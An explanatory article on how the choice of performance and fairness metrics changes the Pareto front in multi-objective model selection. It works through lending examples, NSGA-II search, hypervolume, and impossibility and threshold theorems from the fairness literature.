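# Multi-objective optimisation of accuracy and fairness: how the choice of objectives changes the Pareto front

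## Performance metrics, fairness metrics and the Pareto front

Multi-objective optimisation deals with problems in which two or more goals conflict, so no single solution is best on all of them. One such problem in machine learning is to find models that predict well and treat groups of people fairly. A search over candidate models can treat these goals as separate objectives and return a Pareto front, which is the set of models for which the search found no other model that is better on both. A person then chooses one model from the front.

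To optimise performance and fairness together, a search needs a metric for each. These two metrics are called an objective pair, and there are many candidates for both. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) report in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* that over 20 fairness metrics have been proposed. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Pareto front that a classifier can reach depends critically on the choice of fairness metric.

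### From loan decisions to metrics

In this example, a lender uses a model to approve or refuse applicants from two groups. The lender tests the model on past records with known outcomes. Repayment counts as the positive outcome and approval as the positive decision. Each applicant falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The counts below are for an invented model, model A, and 100 applicants from each group.

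| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): approved, would repay | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| False negatives (FN): refused, would repay | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| False positives (FP): approved, would default | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| True negatives (TN): refused, would default | 10 | 28 | 38 |

The usual performance metrics ignore the groups and use only the last column:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of decisions that are right. Model A scores 158/200 = 0.79.
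- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], the average of the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters refused. Model A scores 0.745.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) and recall (the share of repayers who get approval). Model A scores 0.85.

The same change of policy can affect these metrics very differently. If the lender approves everybody, accuracy drops to 0.70 and balanced accuracy to 0.50, but F1 only drops to 0.82, because its formula does not include true negatives. Approving everybody also removes every difference in treatment between the groups. Achieving that kind of fairness this way therefore lowers F1 only slightly, but makes the model no better than random guessing as measured by balanced accuracy. F1 also depends on which outcome is labelled "positive". If refusal and default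 were labelled positive, the same model A would score 0.64.

Fairness metrics compare the two groups, and they start from rates within each group.

| Rate | Formula within a group of n | Group 1 | Group 2 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / n | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
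| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The base rate describes the applicants, and no model can change it. The other rates depend on the model, and the fairness gaps follow from them:

- Demographic parity gap = |selection rate in group 1 − selection rate in group 2|. For model A it is 0.22. Some studies call it the statistical parity difference.
- Equal opportunity gap = |true positive rate in group 1 − true positive rate in group 2|. For model A it is 0.10.
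- Equalised odds gap = a combination of the differences in true positive rate and in false positive rate.

The last two come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which states them as conditions. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Equalised odds also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in both groups.

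Studies differ in how they combine the two differences in equalised odds, one in true positive rate and one in false positive rate, into a single number. Robertson and colleagues average the absolute differences, which gives 0.15 for model A. Taking the larger absolute difference instead gives 0.20. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) averages the signed differences, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. A model that favours group 1 by 0.10 in true positive rate and group 2 by 0.10 in false positive rate scores 0 on the signed average and 0.10 on both other measures.

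A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, 80 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. Its equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They add that a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages match. Because base rates differ here, accuracy and demographic parity conflict in the search however good the data are, whereas the conflict between accuracy and equalised odds comes from imperfect prediction.

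This argument depends on the recorded outcomes being a sound standard, and someone who thinks past repayment reflects past unequal treatment may not accept that they are. The metrics cannot settle that dispute, because all three gaps are calculated only from group membership, outcome and decision. Hardt and colleagues show that no measure of this kind can distinguish between certain situations that have different causes and may call for different judgements of fairness.

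### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

Suppose the lender has two more models for the same 200 applicants. Model B approves 60 repayers and 6 defaulters in group 1, and 54 repayers and 16 defaulters in group 2. Model C approves 64 repayers and 10 defaulters in group 1, and 48 repayers and 14 defaulters in group 2.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
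| A | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the objectives are accuracy and the demographic parity gap. Model B dominates model C because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more accurate but B has a smaller gap. Dominance does not determine how much accuracy a given reduction in the gap is worth.

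The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model under consideration dominates. Here it consists of A and B. The front depends on which models are considered. If the lender found a fourth model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.03, that model would dominate the other three and be the only one on the front.

Comparing two fronts is harder than comparing two models, because each front may be better in a different region. The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of objective space that a front dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. With the reference point at an accuracy of 0.50 and a gap of 0.50, model B dominates a rectangle of (0.76 − 0.50) × (0.50 − 0.04) = 0.1196. Model A dominates a rectangle of 0.29 × 0.28 = 0.0812, but only a strip of 0.03 × 0.28 = 0.0084 lies outside B's. The front's hypervolume is 0.1196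 + 0.0084 = 0.128. Model C adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's.

If one front is better than another everywhere, it always gets the larger hypervolume, as Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*. This makes hypervolume trustworthy in such cases, but when two fronts cross, the choice of reference point can determine which gets the larger value. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example with two sets of solutions, P and Q. With the reference point at (11, 9), P has a hypervolume of 44 and Q has 40. With the point at (10, 11), P has 48 and Q has 49.

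If one objective varies over a much wider range than the other, it can dominate the hypervolume, so Karl and colleagues recommend rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1. They also note that most studies of this kind either ignore scaling or handle it ad hoc. Two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share the same objective pair, scaling and reference point. The lender therefore can't use a hypervolume of 0.128 for accuracy and demographic parity to judge whether a front for F1 and equal opportunity is better or worse.

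### How NSGA-II searches over model settings

Hyperparameters are settings that a practitioner chooses before training, such as the number and depth of the trees in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), whereas parameters are fitted to the data during training. Hyperparameters seldom refer to group membership, but changing them changes which applicants the model gets wrong, and therefore the gaps between groups. Robertson and colleagues cite several studies in which tuning hyperparameters did about as well as specialised methods for reducing bias.

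There is no formula that leads from a setting to an accuracy or a gap, so a search has to try settings and learn from the results. A popular way to do this is NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced. It keeps a population of solutions, here combinations of settings, and improves it over many generations:

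1. *Train.* The algorithm draws a first population of N combinations at random and trains a model with each.
2. *Score.* It computes both objectives for every model on validation data, which the model did not see in training.
3. *Rank by dominance.* The models that nothing in the population dominates get rank 1. The algorithm sets them aside, finds the models that nothing in the remainder dominates, gives those rank 2, and goes on until every model has a rank.
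4. *Measure crowding.* Within each rank, the algorithm sorts the models along each objective. The models at the two ends get an infinite crowding distance. Every other model gets the distance between its two neighbours, as a fraction of the objective's range, summed over the objectives.
5. *Recombine.* The algorithm picks two models at random and keeps the one with the better rank, or the one with the larger crowding distance if the ranks are equal. Two winners become parents. Crossover mixes their settings into a new combination, and mutation changes some of the values at random. This continues until there are N offspring, which the algorithm trains and scores.
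6. *Select and repeat.* Parents and offspring go into one pool of 2N, and the algorithm ranks the pool again. Whole ranks survive, best first, until the next one no longer fits; from that one, the models with the largest crowding distances fill the remaining places. The N survivors start the next generation.

Crowding distance keeps the population spread out along the front. For example, four models of equal rank might have accuracies of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.70 and gaps of 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.00. The second model has close neighbours on both sides, so its crowding distance is 0.4. The third is far from the fourth, so its crowding distance is 1.8. If only one of these two can stay, the search keeps the third, which is nearer the part of the front it has barely explored.

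Because the last step selects from a merged pool of parents and offspring, a model of rank 1 is not discarded just because its generation is over. If N is 20 and the pool contains 12 models of rank 1 and 15 of rank 2, the next generation consists of all 12 models of rank 1 and the 8 least crowded models of rank 2.

d'Alosio and Moussa give a concrete instance. Each solution in their search holds five random-forest settings, including the number of trees (seven options from 10 to 200) and the maximum depth, plus the share of sensitive attribute values to flip in the training data. The options multiply to 13,230 combinations. With a population of 50 and 25 generations, a run can train about 1,300 models at most, a tenth of the possibilities. Crossover happens with a probability of 60% and mutation with 20%. Robertson and colleagues use a population of 20 and 1,000 evaluations per run.

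The same loop can search over things other than hyperparameters. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) evolves the weights of training examples, with one weight for each combination of sensitive attributes and outcome. With a single two-valued attribute and a two-valued outcome, a solution is four numbers.

NSGA-II only compares scores, so any computable metric can serve as an objective. Gradient-based methods often need a surrogate, a smooth function used in place of the metric, and many rely on scalarisation, which combines the objectives into a single number. NSGA-II becomes less effective with more than a few objectives, and its successor, NSGA-III, is the usual choice for three or more.

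Scores are less exact than the ranking suggests. In the lender's data, changing the decision for one repayer in group 2 changes that group's true positive rate by 1/60, or 0.017, but accuracy by only 0.005. The fairness objective is therefore often noisier than accuracy, and some models reach rank 1 by luck. For this reason, Karl and colleagues advise retraining the chosen combinations and recomputing the front on test data that was not used in the search. Saini and colleagues do this by archiving every set of weights evaluated in the run, retraining a model with each, and building the final front from the test scores.

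### Re-ranking known models and finding different ones

A change of objective pair has two effects, and it is easy to run them together.

The first is on the ranking of existing models. If the lender replaces the demographic parity gap with the equal opportunity gap, model A dominates model B because it has higher accuracy and a smaller gap (0.10 against 0.15). Model C, which B dominated before, has a gap of zero. The front therefore changes from A and B to A and C, although the models and their decisions are the same.

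The fairness objective also affects which models the search trains. Suppose A, B and C turn up early in an NSGA-II run. With demographic parity as the fairness objective, C gets rank 2. It loses its tournaments against A and B, leaves few offspring, and probably drops out when the population is cut back to its fixed size. The run then never trains close variations on C's settings, some of which might be as even between the groups and more accurate. With equal opportunity as the objective, B falls behind instead, and the run never tries the variations on B. After a few dozen generations, the two runs have different models in their archives.

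Plotting one archive under a new pair of metrics shows only the first effect, while running the search again under the new pair shows both. To separate them, one can compute the front of the old search's archive under the new pair and compare it with the front from a search that optimised the new pair directly. Any difference between these fronts is due to the search alone. The direct search is expected to produce the better front, but this is not guaranteed, because both searches are partly random and neither tries every possible solution.

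The choice of which models to rescore also matters. d'Alosio and Moussa optimise accuracy and the demographic parity gap, then compute further performance and fairness metrics only for the non-dominated solutions that the search returns. In the lender's case, this procedure would rescore A and B but leave out C, the fairest of the three by equal opportunity. Rescoring the full archive would include C, but it cannot cover models that the search never trained.

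The size of the second effect depends on how strongly the objectives steer the search. Random search is the limiting case, because it draws every combination independently and picks out the non-dominated models only at the end. Its archive is therefore the same whatever the objective pair, and re-plotting that archive for a different pair loses nothing. Karl and colleagues call random search a competitive baseline and mention a fairness-related task on which it beat several more elaborate methods.

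Saini and colleagues ran their search separately for each combination of two performance metrics and two fairness metrics on eleven datasets, and compared the evolved weights with equal weights and with weights from a fixed formula. The evolved weights performed best on the most datasets when demographic parity was the fairness objective, with either performance metric. They performed best on fewer datasets when the fairness metric was based on false negatives. The benefit of searching therefore varied with the fairness metric, but the study compared weighting methods within each pair of metrics, so it does not separate the effect of the metrics from that of the weighting method.

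Two runs on the same pair of objectives find different models if they start from different random populations, so one run per pair is not enough to tell whether the metrics or the starting point caused a difference. Robertson and colleagues repeat every search with ten random seeds, and d'Alosio and Moussa repeat theirs 20 times with a new split of the data each time.

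## A small lending example under four objective pairs

The lender in this example chooses from a set of models small enough to list in full, so no search is needed and changing the objectives can only re-rank the models. The lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and a credit score that sorts them into three bands. In both groups, 90% of people in the high band repay, 60% in the middle band and 20% in the low band. The groups differ only in how many people are in each band: 50, 30 and 20 in group A, and 20, 30 and 50 in group B. Group A therefore has 45 + 18 + 4 = 67 repayers and group B has 18 + 18 + 10 = 46, so the base rates are 0.67 and 0.46.

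In each group the lender can approve nobody, the high band, the top two bands or everybody. It can choose differently for the two groups, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 rules. Performance is either accuracy or profit, where a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 2. These amounts are invented. A real lender's amounts would depend on interest rates and how much it recovers from defaulted loans.

| Group | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct decisions | Profit |
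|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High band | 45 | 5 | 0.672 | 0.152 | 73 | 35 |
| A | Top two bands | 63 | 17 | 0.940 | 0.515 | 79 | 29 |
| A | Everybody | 67 | 33 | 1 | 1 | 67 | 1 |
| B | High band | 18 | 2 | 0.391 | 0.037 | 70 | 14 |
| B | Top two bands | 36 | 14 | 0.783 | 0.259 | 76 | 8 |
| B | Everybody | 46 | 54 | 1 | 1 | 46 | −62 |

Approving nobody gives 33 correct decisions in group A and 54 in group B, with no profit or loss. Each of the 16 rules combines one option for A with one for B. Approving the top two bands in both groups, for example, gives 79 + 76 = 155 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 77.5%, and a profit of 29 + 8 = 37.

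### The four fronts

Only six of the 16 rules are on at least one of the four fronts. The table lists these six and, in the last row, a seventh for comparison.

| Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy | Profit | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | Top two | 77.5% | 37 | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| High | Top two | 74.5% | 43 | 0 | 0.111 |
| High | High | 71.5% | 49 | 0.30 | 0.280 |
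| Top two | Everybody | 62.5% | −33 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Everybody | Everybody | 56.5% | −61 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | Nobody | 43.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top two | High | 74.5% | 43 | 0.60 | 0.549 |

- Accuracy with demographic parity: the front has two rules, top two bands in both groups (77.5%, gap 0.30) and high band in A with top two in B (74.5%, gap 0).
- Accuracy with equal opportunity: the same two rules stay on the front, with gaps of 0.158 and 0.111. Two more join them: top two in A with everybody in B (62.5%, gap 0.060) and everybody in both groups (56.5%, gap 0).
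- Profit with demographic parity: the front is high band in both groups (49, gap 0.30) and high band in A with top two in B (43, gap 0).
- Profit with equal opportunity: those two rules are on the front with gaps of 0.280 and 0.111, and refusing everybody joins them (0, gap 0).

The most accurate rule earns 37. The rule that approves the high band in A and the top two bands in B earns 43 and has smaller fairness gaps, so it dominates the most accurate rule under either fairness metric once profit replaces accuracy. A lender that kept only the front for accuracy and demographic parity would also have discarded the most profitable rule. Robertson and colleagues measure such losses in real searches as "contrast", the hypervolume lost on one objective pair when the search optimised another.

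The performance metric also determines which policy is at the fair end of the front, so two lenders with the same fairness metric could find opposite policies there. Approving everybody and refusing everybody both give an equal opportunity gap of zero. Approving everybody is more accurate because more than half of the applicants repay, but refusing everybody is more profitable because lending to all 200 loses 61.

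### Why one rule is on all four fronts

The rule that approves the high band in A and the top two bands in B, which we call the mixed rule, is on every front. This is partly because of how it performs on accuracy and profit. Approving someone is more likely to be correct than refusing them if their chance of repaying, q, is above 1/2. It is profitable on average if q − 2(1 − q) is positive, which means q must be above 2/3. Only the middle band, at 0.6, is between these thresholds, so it is the only band where approving improves accuracy but reduces profit. The most accurate rule approves this band in both groups, the most profitable rule refuses it in both, and the mixed rule approves it only in B. The mixed rule therefore makes 6 fewer correct decisions out of 200 than the most accurate rule, and earns 6 units less profit than the most profitable.

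The reverse rule, top two in A and high band in B, does exactly as well: it also has an accuracy of 74.5% and a profit of 43. But its gaps are 0.60 and 0.549, so it is on no front at all. To see why the mixed rule has much smaller gaps, start from an identity that holds in any group:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Under the mixed rule, the share of group A that gets a loan is 0.67 × 0.672 + 0.33 × 0.152 = 0.50, and the share of group B is 0.46 × 0.783 + 0.54 × 0.259 = 0.50. In each sum, the first product is the share of the group who repay and get a loan, and the second is the share who default and get a loan.

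Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Subtracting group B's identity from group A's splits the difference in selection rates into three terms:

p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

The first two come from treating repayers, or defaulters, differently in the two groups. The third is the difference in base rates multiplied by how well the rule separates repayers from defaulters in group B. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives a more general version of this split that covers whole distributions of scores.

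| Rule | True positive rates | False positive rates | Base rates | Difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two in both groups | 0.106 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.300 |
| High band in both groups | 0.188 | 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.300 |
| Mixed rule | −0.074 | −0.036 | 0.110 | 0 |

When the lender uses the same cut-off for both groups, all three terms favour group A. Making the cut-off stricter in A than in B reduces the first two terms, so at first it shrinks both gaps. The mixed rule goes past the point where the true positive rates are equal, so the approval rate for repayers is 0.111 higher in B than in A. This advantage and a similar one for defaulters in B cancel the base-rate term and make the selection rates equal. Both gaps are smaller than under either of the rules with a common cut-off. Only three rules have a smaller equal opportunity gap, and none of them is profitable or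 has an accuracy above 62.5%.

The mixed rule is on all four fronts also because the list of rules is short. Suppose the lender could approve a random share of a band. Approving the high band and 41% of the middle band in A, and the top two bands in B, would equalise the true positive rates at an expected accuracy of 75.7%, which dominates the mixed rule on accuracy and equal opportunity. For profit, approving the high band in A, and the high band plus 72% of the middle band in B, would also equalise the true positive rates and earn 44.7. The mixed rule, approving everybody and refusing everybody would then all drop off both equal opportunity fronts. The mixed rule would stay on both demographic parity fronts, because no other rule with equal selection rates is as accurate or as profitable.

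### Equal and unequal base rates

If the base rates are equal, the third term is zero. A rule with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates then also has equal selection rates, so equalised odds implies demographic parity. If group B also had the same mix of bands as group A, approving the top two bands in both groups would have an accuracy of 79% and no gap of any kind. That rule alone would form the front for accuracy under either fairness metric. The choice of performance metric would still matter, because the front for profit would consist of approving only the high band in both groups.

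Equal base rates alone do not remove the conflict between accuracy and fairness. Suppose group B had 30, 65 and 5 people in the three bands. Its base rate would be 0.67, the same as A's, but approving the top two bands in both groups would give selection rates of 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B, and true positive rates of 0.940 and 0.985. These rates differ because the groups have equally many repayers but the score spreads them differently over the bands.

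A rule that satisfies equalised odds has a demographic parity gap equal to the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). When base rates differ, this product is zero only if TPR = FPR, which means that repayers and defaulters are equally likely to get a loan. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this and conclude that satisfying both criteria requires either equal base rates or random selection. Among the 16 rules, only approving everybody and refusing everybody satisfy both.

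Giving up one of the two criteria can keep the loss of accuracy fairly small. If the lender approves the high band in both groups, plus a random 21% of the middle band in A and 86% of it in B, the true positive rate is 0.729 and the false positive rate 0.229 in each group. This policy satisfies equalised odds exactly, with an accuracy of 74.7%, less than three points below the maximum. The demographic parity gap is 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105.

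Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it can hold together with demographic parity even when base rates differ, as long as the false positive rates differ enough to equalise the selection rates. In a hypothetical mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay, as do 200 of 2,000 young workers. A bank that selects 1,400 repayers and 400 defaulters from the first group, and 140 repayers and 460 defaulters from the second, has a selection rate of 0.30 and a true positive rate of 0.70 in both groups, so both gaps are zero. Yet 77% of the selected young workers will default, against 22% of the selected experienced workers. Hardt and colleagues warned that demographic parity allows careless selection in one group, and in this example adding equal opportunity does not prevent it.

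The first lender could similarly start from the mixed rule and choose worse applicants in group B, so that 31 of its 50 loans there, rather than 36, went to repayers. The demographic parity gap would still be zero, the equal opportunity gap would shrink from 0.111 to 0.002, and accuracy would fall from 74.5% to 69.5%.

### What the impossibility results say

The two best-known impossibility results concern a different combination of criteria. Both address a dispute over COMPAS, a score used to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Supporters of the score replied that a given rating meant the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

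Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that serve as estimated probabilities of a positive outcome. They state three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, among the people with score v, a share v have a positive outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
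- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that everyone with the same features has the same outcome.

In the proof, let y be the average score of people with a positive outcome and x the average score of people with a negative one. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. In the lending example this gives two equations, 0.33x + 0.67y = 0.67 and 0.54x + 0.46y = 0.46. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the lender uses each band's repayment rate as its score, the score is calibrated but not balanced, because repayers average 0.78 in group A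 and 0.63 in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, deals with yes-or-no classifications. Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people classified as positive who really are positive, to be the same in both groups. Error rate balance requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, the same condition as equalised odds. Chouldechova's result is that a classifier with predictive parity cannot have error rate balance when the base rates differ. It follows from a second identity, where FNR is the false negative rate, 1 − TPR:

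FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rate p is not, FPR must differ unless the classifier makes no false positive errors. In that case PPV = 1, and both sides of the identity are zero for any base rate.

Approving the high band in both groups illustrates the conflict. The PPV is 0.90 in each group, so predictive parity holds exactly, but the true positive rates are 0.672 and 0.391, and the false positive rates are 0.152 and 0.037. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The COMPAS score had approximate predictive parity at high-risk cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates were unequal across the range of cut-offs.

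### Why these results do not determine the front

Under the impossibility results, certain sets of criteria cannot all be satisfied exactly at the same time. Each objective pair contains only one fairness metric, and in the lending example that metric reaches zero on all four fronts. Neither calibration nor predictive parity is an objective. The theorems depend on the base rates, which are 0.67 and 0.46 throughout, but the four fronts have two, four, two and three rules. Allowing the lender to approve a random share of a band also changes the equal opportunity fronts without changing the base rates.

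The theorems also have less force when a small gap is acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which the data must come ever closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted violations of their three conditions shrink towards zero. This result describes the limit, and a tolerance that people accept in practice may be far from it. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that a difference in false positive rates of 2%, 5% or even 10% may be satisfactory, depending on the use. With a small margin like this, they find many models that roughly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV together, even when base rates differ moderately. Part of their analysis shows only which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible, and a given dataset may not support a model with those rates. They therefore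 also searched five real datasets and found such models. These were often easier to find when the number of positive decisions was small, as when a lender has few loans to give.

For demographic parity and equalised odds, Matsui Smola and Smola give an inequality that shows how much tolerance is enough. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (demographic parity gap + equalised odds gap) / base-rate gap,

where the equalised odds gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates. If the lender accepts gaps of up to 0.05 on both metrics, TPR − FPR can be at most 0.10 / 0.21 = 0.48. If it accepts 0.105, half the base-rate gap, the limit reaches 1 and no longer restricts anything. The mixed rule, with gaps of 0 and 0.111, has a limit of 0.528 and reaches 0.520 in group A and 0.523 in group B. It is therefore close to the best possible separation of repayers from defaulters for a rule with such small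 gaps.

This inequality does determine part of one front, the one for TPR − FPR and the sum of the two gaps. That front starts as a straight line, and the base-rate gap fixes its slope. The line ends at the highest TPR − FPR that a rule can reach with exact equalised odds, which is 0.5 for the lender. Beyond that point the front bends below the line by an amount that depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola computed the front for COMPAS and two income datasets, and found the straight part and the bend in all three.

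The fronts for other objective pairs may have no straight part. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that, if every possible decision rule is available, the location of the front depends on the population, the fairness score, and the value of each outcome to the decision-maker and to the people affected. The population affects the front through its base rates and also through how the chances of repayment are spread within each group, as the example with 30, 65 and 5 people in the bands showed.

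## What the front looks like when it can be computed exactly

The lender in the last example could choose from 16 rules. Wilms and Heitz consider every possible rule, including lotteries and rules that treat the two groups differently, and work out what form the rules on the front must take. In lending terms, they assume the lender knows each applicant's probability of repaying, p, given the application data. Under that assumption the front is exact, and no model trained on the same data can beat it.

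### Utilities for the lender and the applicant

Every decision has four possible outcomes. Wilms and Heitz give each outcome one value for the decision-maker (the lender) and another for the person affected (the applicant). Approving a repayer must be worth more to the lender than refusing one, and refusing a defaulter must be worth more than approving one. The applicant's values can be anything.

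| Values | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay | Approved, would default | Approved, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender: accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lender: profit in the three-band example | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Lender: Wilms and Heitz's synthetic example | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Applicant: any approval counts as a benefit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicant: a loan helps repayers and harms defaulters | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

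Write u with two indices for the lender's values, the first for the decision (1 = approve) and the second for the outcome (1 = repay). Approving an applicant rather than refusing them changes the lender's expected utility by

L(p) = p × (u₁₁ − u₀₁) + (1 − p) × (u₁₀ − u₀₀).

In the synthetic example, L(p) = 1.5p − 0.5, so approval is worthwhile when p is above 1/3. The same formula gives thresholds of 1/2 for accuracy and 2/3 for the earlier profit figures, matching the three-band example. Replacing u with the applicant's values, v, gives B(p), the applicant's expected gain from approval.

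The fairness score compares the groups' averages of the applicant's utility. It can be the absolute difference between them, as it is here, or another function, such as the average of the worse-off group. Several familiar metrics are special cases:

- If every approval is worth 1 and every refusal 0, a group's average is its selection rate, and the score is the demographic parity gap.
- If the average of the same values covers only repayers, it is the true positive rate, and the score is the equal opportunity gap. Averaging over defaulters gives the false positive rate.
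- If repayers count 1 and defaulters 0, and the average covers only approved applicants, it is the group's precision, or positive predictive value.

### Why the best rules are thresholds

Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the front applies a deterministic threshold to p in each group. The threshold can differ between groups, and each can be a lower or an upper threshold. A lower threshold approves everyone whose p is at least some value t, while an upper threshold approves everyone whose p is below t, the people less likely to repay. Many pairs of thresholds are dominated, so they are not on the front.

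Hardt and colleagues, and *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), had already proved that lower thresholds are optimal when a rule must satisfy certain fairness criteria exactly, including equal selection rates and equal false positive rates. The new theorem also covers partial fairness, so it applies to the whole front.

The proof is an exchange argument:

1. Take a rule that is not a threshold in some group, and note that group's average applicant utility.
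2. Choose two values of p within the group, and change the share of people approved at each, in the proportion that leaves the average as it was.
3. Work out the effect on the lender. Unless the rule is already a threshold, at least one such change raises the lender's utility.
4. The group's average has not moved, so the fairness score has not moved either. The new rule is better for the lender and equally fair, so it dominates the old one.

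With the lender's values from the synthetic example, moving an approval from someone with p = 0.4 to someone with p = 0.9 gains the lender 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 and leaves the selection rate unchanged. The lender can keep gaining from such swaps until everyone approved has a higher p than everyone refused, so the best rule for a given selection rate is a lower threshold on p. For a given true positive rate, the lender must instead keep the expected number of approved repayers constant. Nine applicants at 0.4 and four at 0.9 both contain 3.6 expected repayers, but the nine are worth 0.9 to the lender and the four are worth 3.4, so the best rule is again a lower threshold.

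The outcome can be different if loans harm defaulters. With the last row of the table, B(p) = 2p − 1, which is negative below 1/2. Suppose the lender approves one more person at 0.2 and one more at 0.8. Their expected changes in utility, −0.6 and +0.6, cancel out, while the lender gains −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5. The lender can go on adding such pairs until it has approved everybody on one side of 1/2. What happens next depends on the side:

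- If it has approved everyone above 1/2, it still has to choose among people below 1/2. One approval at 0.2 lowers the group's average as much as three at 0.4, but the one costs the lender 0.2 and the three earn it 0.3. The lender does best by starting with the higher probabilities, which gives a lower threshold.
- If it has approved everyone below 1/2, it has to choose among people above 1/2. One approval at 0.9 raises the group's average as much as four at 0.6, but the one earns 0.85 and the four earn 1.6. The lender does best by refusing the people with the highest probabilities, which gives an upper threshold.

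For averages over a whole group, an upper threshold can be optimal only if B(p) changes sign between p = 0 and p = 1, meaning that approval is good for some applicants and bad for others. B(p) is 1 for the selection rate and proportional to p for the true positive rate, so an upper threshold is never optimal for either. Even when B(p) changes sign, whether an upper threshold is optimal depends on the two groups and on how small a gap the lender wants.

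In the three-band example, some of the best rules approved a random share of the people in a band. Those were also threshold rules, but many people had the same p, exactly at the threshold. When p varies continuously, almost no one is exactly at the threshold, so no random selection is needed.

### One population, two fairness scores

Wilms and Heitz illustrate the theorem with two invented groups of equal size. In each group, the probabilities p follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Group 0 has parameters 4.5 and 5.5, which give an average p of 0.45, and group 1 has parameters 5 and 3, which give 0.625. They try lower and upper thresholds in steps of 0.001, which gives about 2,000 options per group and four million rules in all, and keep the rules that no other rule dominates. Both objectives can be computed from the distribution of p in each group, so no individual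 predictions are needed.

When the fairness score is the gap in selection rates, every rule on the front uses lower-bound thresholds in both groups. When the score is the gap in average benefit, and loans help repayers and harm defaulters, the front uses lower-bound thresholds in both groups only where the gap is above 0.18. Below 0.18, which covers most of the front, the best rules use a lower-bound threshold for group 0 and an upper-bound threshold for group 1.

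The second set of applicant values is plausible. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a medical treatment that can save sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, assume the same pattern for loans, which in their example benefit people who repay them and harm people who default.

Wilms and Heitz show the fronts as plots. The approximate figures below follow from their distributions and utilities.

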